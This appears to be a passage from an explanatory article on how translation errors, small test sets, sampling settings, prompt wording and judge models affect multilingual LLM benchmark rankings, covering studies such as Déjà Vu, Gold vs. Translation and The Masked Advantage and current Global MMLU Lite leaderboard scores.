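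That estimate is rough because it rests on a correlation, and questions that are hard to translate may also be harder in ways that a model's English answer doesn't show. The error labels are uncertain too. When professional translators marked errors in 225 translated items, GPT-5.2 matched them better than any other system, but its agreement score was only 0.55 out of 1.

The researchers also estimated how the eight models would rank if the translations had no errors, and the order barely changed. They concluded that errors lower scores but usually don't change which model scores higher. However, their calculation assumes that an error has the same basic effect on every model, so removing the errors raises all the scores by similar amounts. This method would not detect whether some models are better than others at working out what a bad translation was supposed to mean.

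## 2025 and 2026: Kreutzer's evaluation studies and tests against locally written questions

In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found a case where machine translation did favour one model over another. They argue more broadly that people who test multilingual language models are repeating mistakes that machine translation researchers made years ago and have largely learned to avoid.

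In 2018, for example, a team announced that its system translated Chinese news as well as people did. Other researchers then found that translationese had made the test easier. Scores on BLEU, the field's standard automatic metric, also varied with the software used to compute them, until a shared program, SacreBLEU, standardized the calculation.

Kreutzer and colleagues focused on tests in which a model writes a full answer. These tests often have no answer key, so testers have another model pick the better of two answers. Most public multilingual tests in their survey used translated prompts, and most had fewer than 500 prompts per language. In machine translation, about 1,500 sentences are usually enough to rank even systems of similar quality.

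### Translated prompts, chance and wording

To isolate the effect of translation, the team took 250 human-written prompts in each of five languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish) and translated each prompt into another language and back. They then used GPT-4o to compare answers from Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B.

On the original prompts, Aya Expanse had a lead of 0.18, which is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. Without ties, that would be 59% against 41%. Kreutzer and colleagues report that the lead rose to 0.32 on average with translated prompts, but their breakdown by translator shows a rise of that size for only one of the four systems they used:

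| Translator | Quality of the prompts after the round trip (xCOMET, out of 100) | Change in Aya Expanse 8B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 93.7 | +0.02 |
| Command A (Cohere) | 92.8 | +0.05 |
| Aya Expanse 32B (Cohere) | 90.6 | +0.14 |
| NLLB (Meta) | 90.0 | +0.06 |

Averaged over all four, the lead rose to about 0.25. The researchers suspect that Aya Expanse was trained on a lot of translated text and so handled its flaws better. But prompts from the bigger model in the same family had the largest effect, more than twice the effect of NLLB's slightly worse prompts. Aya Expanse 8B may simply do well on text from a related model, which is the kind of problem Singh and colleagues tried to avoid by using Google Translate.

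Kreutzer and colleagues recommend using prompts originally written in the language being tested. If testers have to translate prompts, the researchers advise them to choose the best translation system for the task, measure translation quality on a representative sample and publish the result.

The team also recommends significance tests, which check whether chance could easily explain a difference. They compared Aya Expanse 8B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages. Aya Expanse led by 0.49 on average, but its margin ranged from -0.21 in English to 0.93 in Hebrew. A few prompts were enough for a significant result in Hebrew, while 300 were not enough in Chinese.

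Running many such tests makes false positives more likely. Comparing two equally good models in each of Global MMLU's 42 languages at the usual 5% threshold would produce a "significant" difference in about two languages by chance. The researchers therefore advise using a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons and considering whether a difference is big enough for people to notice.

In their own experiment, they set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 1.0. This hurt Qwen's answers, and no significance test would have revealed the problem. In Japanese, Aya Expanse led Qwen by 0.43 at that setting but trailed by 0.10 at a temperature of zero. In Portuguese, its lead of 0.19 became a deficit of 0.12. Aya Expanse's average lead of 0.49 is therefore inflated, as the team acknowledges in an appendix.

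Even the wording of an instruction can reorder models on a multiple-choice exam. The team gave three models the German questions from INCLUDE, a collection of questions from local academic and professional exams in 44 languages. Each instruction asked the model to reply with only the letter of the correct answer:

| Style of instruction | Aya Expanse 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
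| Neutral | 46.0% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| Chatty | 48.9% | 48.2% | 49.6% |
| Emphatic | 42.4% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

Llama came first with the neutral instruction and last with the chatty one. These percentages all fit a test of 139 questions, so each question is worth 0.7 points. With the chatty instruction, one question separated first place from second, and one more separated second from third. The order was still partly consistent across wordings. The team tried six in English and six in German, and Aya Expanse came last or tied for last with ten of the twelve.

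Averages across languages can also hide changes in rank. On a European leaderboard, Mixtral 8x7B came first on translated MMLU in languages with more than 50 million speakers, and Mistral NeMo came third. In languages with fewer than 10 million speakers, they swapped places.

In January 2025, Cohere published *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Multilingual LLM Benchmarking*, a post by Kreutzer, Adithya Hulagadri of AI Singapore and two others. *Déjà Vu* cites the post for the point that results in languages a model wasn't trained on can distort a ranking based on averages.

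### Why Kreutzer left out multiple-choice exams

Apart from these illustrations, Kreutzer and colleagues left multiple-choice exams out of their study. They regard such exams mainly as tests of knowledge that do not reliably predict how well a model writes. Many of the exams have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from another.

All of this applies to Global MMLU, which they list among the many versions of MMLU. A high score in Yoruba shows that a model can read a Yoruba question and pick the right letter, but not that it can explain the answer in good Yoruba. Reports on multilingual MMLU also rarely specify whether testers compared the probabilities the model assigned to each letter or graded the letter it wrote, although the method can affect how models rank.

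One alternative is to remove the four options, let the model answer freely and have another model decide whether the answer is correct. Researchers have tried this in English, but Kreutzer and colleagues knew of no multilingual version.

Open-ended answers are much harder to grade than multiple-choice ones. For 18 languages, the team compared four judge models' verdicts with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.20 to 0.28, and the best judge varied by language. The votes may explain some of the disagreement, since people called 27% to 43% of comparisons a tie, depending on the language.

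More recent government tests also found problems with automatic judges. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint project, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that translated more than 6,000 safety prompts into ten languages. Judge models' verdicts differed most from human experts' verdicts in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so the problem is not limited to low-resource languages.

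Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that a shortage of test data leaves safety problems undetected. Developers test safety mostly in English, and few other languages have reliable tests. Earlier research found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers more often in lower-resource languages. Judge models are probably less reliable in these languages too, which makes it harder to tell whether a new model is better.

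The paper recommends that governments support both translated tests, which allow comparisons between languages, and tests written for a particular language. It also recommends that developers state which languages a model supports and how well it performs in each. Locally written tests require speakers of the language, who can be hard to find. In Cohere's Aya project, 35 volunteers were working on Burmese until civil war forced them to withdraw.

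### Culturally adapted training prompts

Developers can also try to reduce the cultural gap in a model's scores by changing its training. Kreutzer co-wrote *The Art of Asking*, an October 2025 study led by David Mora. The team translated 10,000 English prompts into each of 12 languages, then used Google's Gemma 3 27B to rewrite the translations in several ways.

In a German example, the first version of a prompt about Thanksgiving dishes used a more natural German word for the holiday. The second, cultural version asked about Christmas in Germany instead, and the third made the task harder. Gemma also wrote the answers, and the team trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on each set.

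They then tested the models on Global MMLU Lite in English, German and Spanish:

| Training prompts | Culturally agnostic questions | Culturally sensitive questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 67.7% | 60.5% | 7.2 |
| Rewritten to sound natural | 67.6% | 63.5% | 4.1 |
| Culturally adapted | 70.0% | 67.0% | 3.0 |
| Made harder | 70.8% | 66.6% | 4.2 |
| Half culturally adapted, half made harder | 68.3% | 64.2% | 4.1 |

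Making the prompts sound natural cut the gap to 4.1 points. The team then adapted those prompts culturally, which left the smallest gap but reduced it by only about 1.1 more points. That is about two questions per language, which could easily be chance.

The INCLUDE results also cast doubt on culture as the main cause. On its questions about culture, the model trained on translated prompts scored 52.4%, the one trained on culturally adapted prompts scored 56.8%, and the one trained on harder prompts scored 58.1%. Better prompts of either kind seem to have helped, and the study gives little reason to think that cultural content helped with cultural questions in particular.

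### Do translated exams predict results on local ones?

INCLUDE avoids both translation errors and the American content of MMLU, but its questions differ from language to language, so its scores are not directly comparable across languages. Some of its sections are also small, with 224 questions in Estonian and 534 in Lithuanian. Angelika Romanou and Shivalika Singh, the first two people listed on the Global MMLU paper, also worked on INCLUDE.

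In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues tested whether translated exams rank models in the same order as locally written ones, which would make them a reasonable substitute. They ran 29 models on seven local tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages and compared each test with about 2,800 MMLU questions in the same language. People had labelled these questions for Global MMLU, but the study used DeepL's translations of them.

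The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models two tests rank in the same order. It is 1 if the order matches for every pair and 0 if it matches for half of them.

| Local test | Questions | Agreement with translated MMLU (tau) | Models in both top fives | Added value of translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams (Skolprov) | 545 | 0.89 | 5 | Robust |
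| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 0.88 | 5 | Robust |
| Lithuanian INCLUDE | 534 | 0.87 | 5 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 3,600 | 0.85 | 4 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 0.82 | 3 | Marginal |
| Estonian INCLUDE | 224 | 0.72 | 3 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 1,292 | 0.51 | 3 | None found |

Twenty-nine models make 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means that the two tests rank about 22 of those pairs in opposite order, and a tau of 0.51 means that they do so for about 99.

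Some of this agreement is expected, because the models ranged from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters and large models beat small ones on most tests. The last column of the table corrects for this. Thellmann and colleagues predicted each model's local score from its size and its result on a reading test in the same language. They then added its translated MMLU score as a predictor and checked whether the prediction improved.

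For Skolprov, translated MMLU explained a further 12.8% of the variation in scores. For the Estonian school exams it added only 2.4%, mainly because model size and reading ability already explained 95.4%. The team called a result robust only if it also held when they left out each of the 17 model families in turn. The Danish result did not hold when they left out any one of Cohere's models, Meta's Llama family or Alibaba's Qwen family.

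Translated MMLU was least useful for SwedishFacts, which asks about people and events in Sweden. This is unsurprising because an American exam contains little about them. But the format may also be partly responsible, since SwedishFacts was the only test without answer options. A multiple-choice version of the same questions would help separate the effects of content and format.

Translated MMLU predicted results on the Norwegian quiz well, even though the quiz covers Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs. Local content alone therefore did not make translated MMLU a poor guide. Within translated MMLU, models ranked very similarly on culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions (tau of 0.91 to 0.94). This makes the rank changes in the 2024 experiment look less important, although similar rankings across models of such different sizes can hide swaps between models with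 close scores.

Translated MMLU therefore seems a fair guide for a developer choosing a model for a Swedish school, but it would be a poor one for a service that answers questions about Swedish public life. Even if two tests rank models similarly, their scores are not interchangeable, because all the models could do much worse on questions about Sweden than their MMLU results suggest. The evidence comes only from European languages and a single translation system, so the findings may not apply to a language such as Yoruba.

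### Separating language ability from local knowledge

A low score in a local language can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it struggles with the language. *The Masked Advantage* (June 2026) tries to separate these explanations for about 80 models and 13 languages. The researchers tested the models in both English and the local language, using culturally agnostic questions from Global MMLU and culture-specific questions from local exams, which they translated into English.

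They estimated a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, separately for each language and type of question. The probability of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On the agnostic questions, every model's ability was lower in every local language than in English, by 0.79 on average. A drop of that size would reduce a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 80% in English to about 64% in the local language.

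The researchers treated the difference on agnostic questions as the effect of weaker language skills and subtracted it from the difference on local questions. Models did worse in Telugu and Nepali, for instance, by 1.22 on agnostic questions but by only 0.27 on local ones. The difference of 0.95 is the estimated advantage of asking about local knowledge in the local language. This advantage was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. It was larger for Chinese models in Chinese than for other models (1.44 against 0.74).

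The calculation assumes that translation does not change a question's difficulty. If translation makes questions harder, the estimated advantage is too large for two reasons. The agnostic questions were translated from English, which would lower the local-language results. The local exam questions were translated into English, which would lower the English results.

Translation errors probably don't explain all of it. The 2026 study of their effect on scores found an overall loss of about 4.3 points, or roughly 0.2 on this scale for a model with 65% accuracy. The average advantage was larger, from 0.68 to 0.95 depending on how much digital text the languages have. Native speakers had also removed poor English translations of the local questions. But the 4.3-point loss was measured in European languages, and the largest advantage was in Telugu and Nepali, where machine translation may lower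 scores more. The 98% figure is therefore less certain than it looks.

*The Masked Advantage* suggests that a model with a weak score on a translated exam may still know a good deal about the local culture, though the paper does not test whether translated exams predict local results. In the strongest models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the local-language advantage was usually visible without any correction, because they answered most local questions better in the local language than in English.

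### Current scores on Global MMLU Lite

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first on the Lite leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, with an average of 93.2% across 16 languages. Gemini 3 Flash Preview has 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview has 92.2%.

Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* also lists the leader in each language. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first in 13 of them, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is first in English, Chinese and Korean. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, but none is listed as a leader. Artificial Analysis has probably not tested them on Lite.

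With 400 questions per language, one percentage point is four questions, and a score of 93.2% in a single language has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Comparing two models is somewhat more precise because they answer the same questions, but a one-point lead would still be weak evidence that one is better. Such a lead could mean that the models differed on only four questions and the leader got all four right. If two equally good models differed on four questions, one of them would get all four right one time in eight.

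An average over 16 languages is more reliable because it covers 6,400 answers, but they are answers to the same 400 questions. A model that happens to answer a question about an obscure American law correctly in one language may do so in all 16. The margin of error for the average is therefore between 0.6 points, if all the answers were independent, and the 2.5 points for a single language, so a lead of half a point could easily be chance.

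The leading models also have little room left to improve. At 93.2%, a model misses about 27 of 400 questions, and some of those may have faulty translations or wrong answers in the key. Singh and colleagues recommended scoring culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions separately. Artificial Analysis breaks the scores down by language but not in this way. Even if it did, each half would have only 200 questions per language and a margin of error of about 3.5 points.
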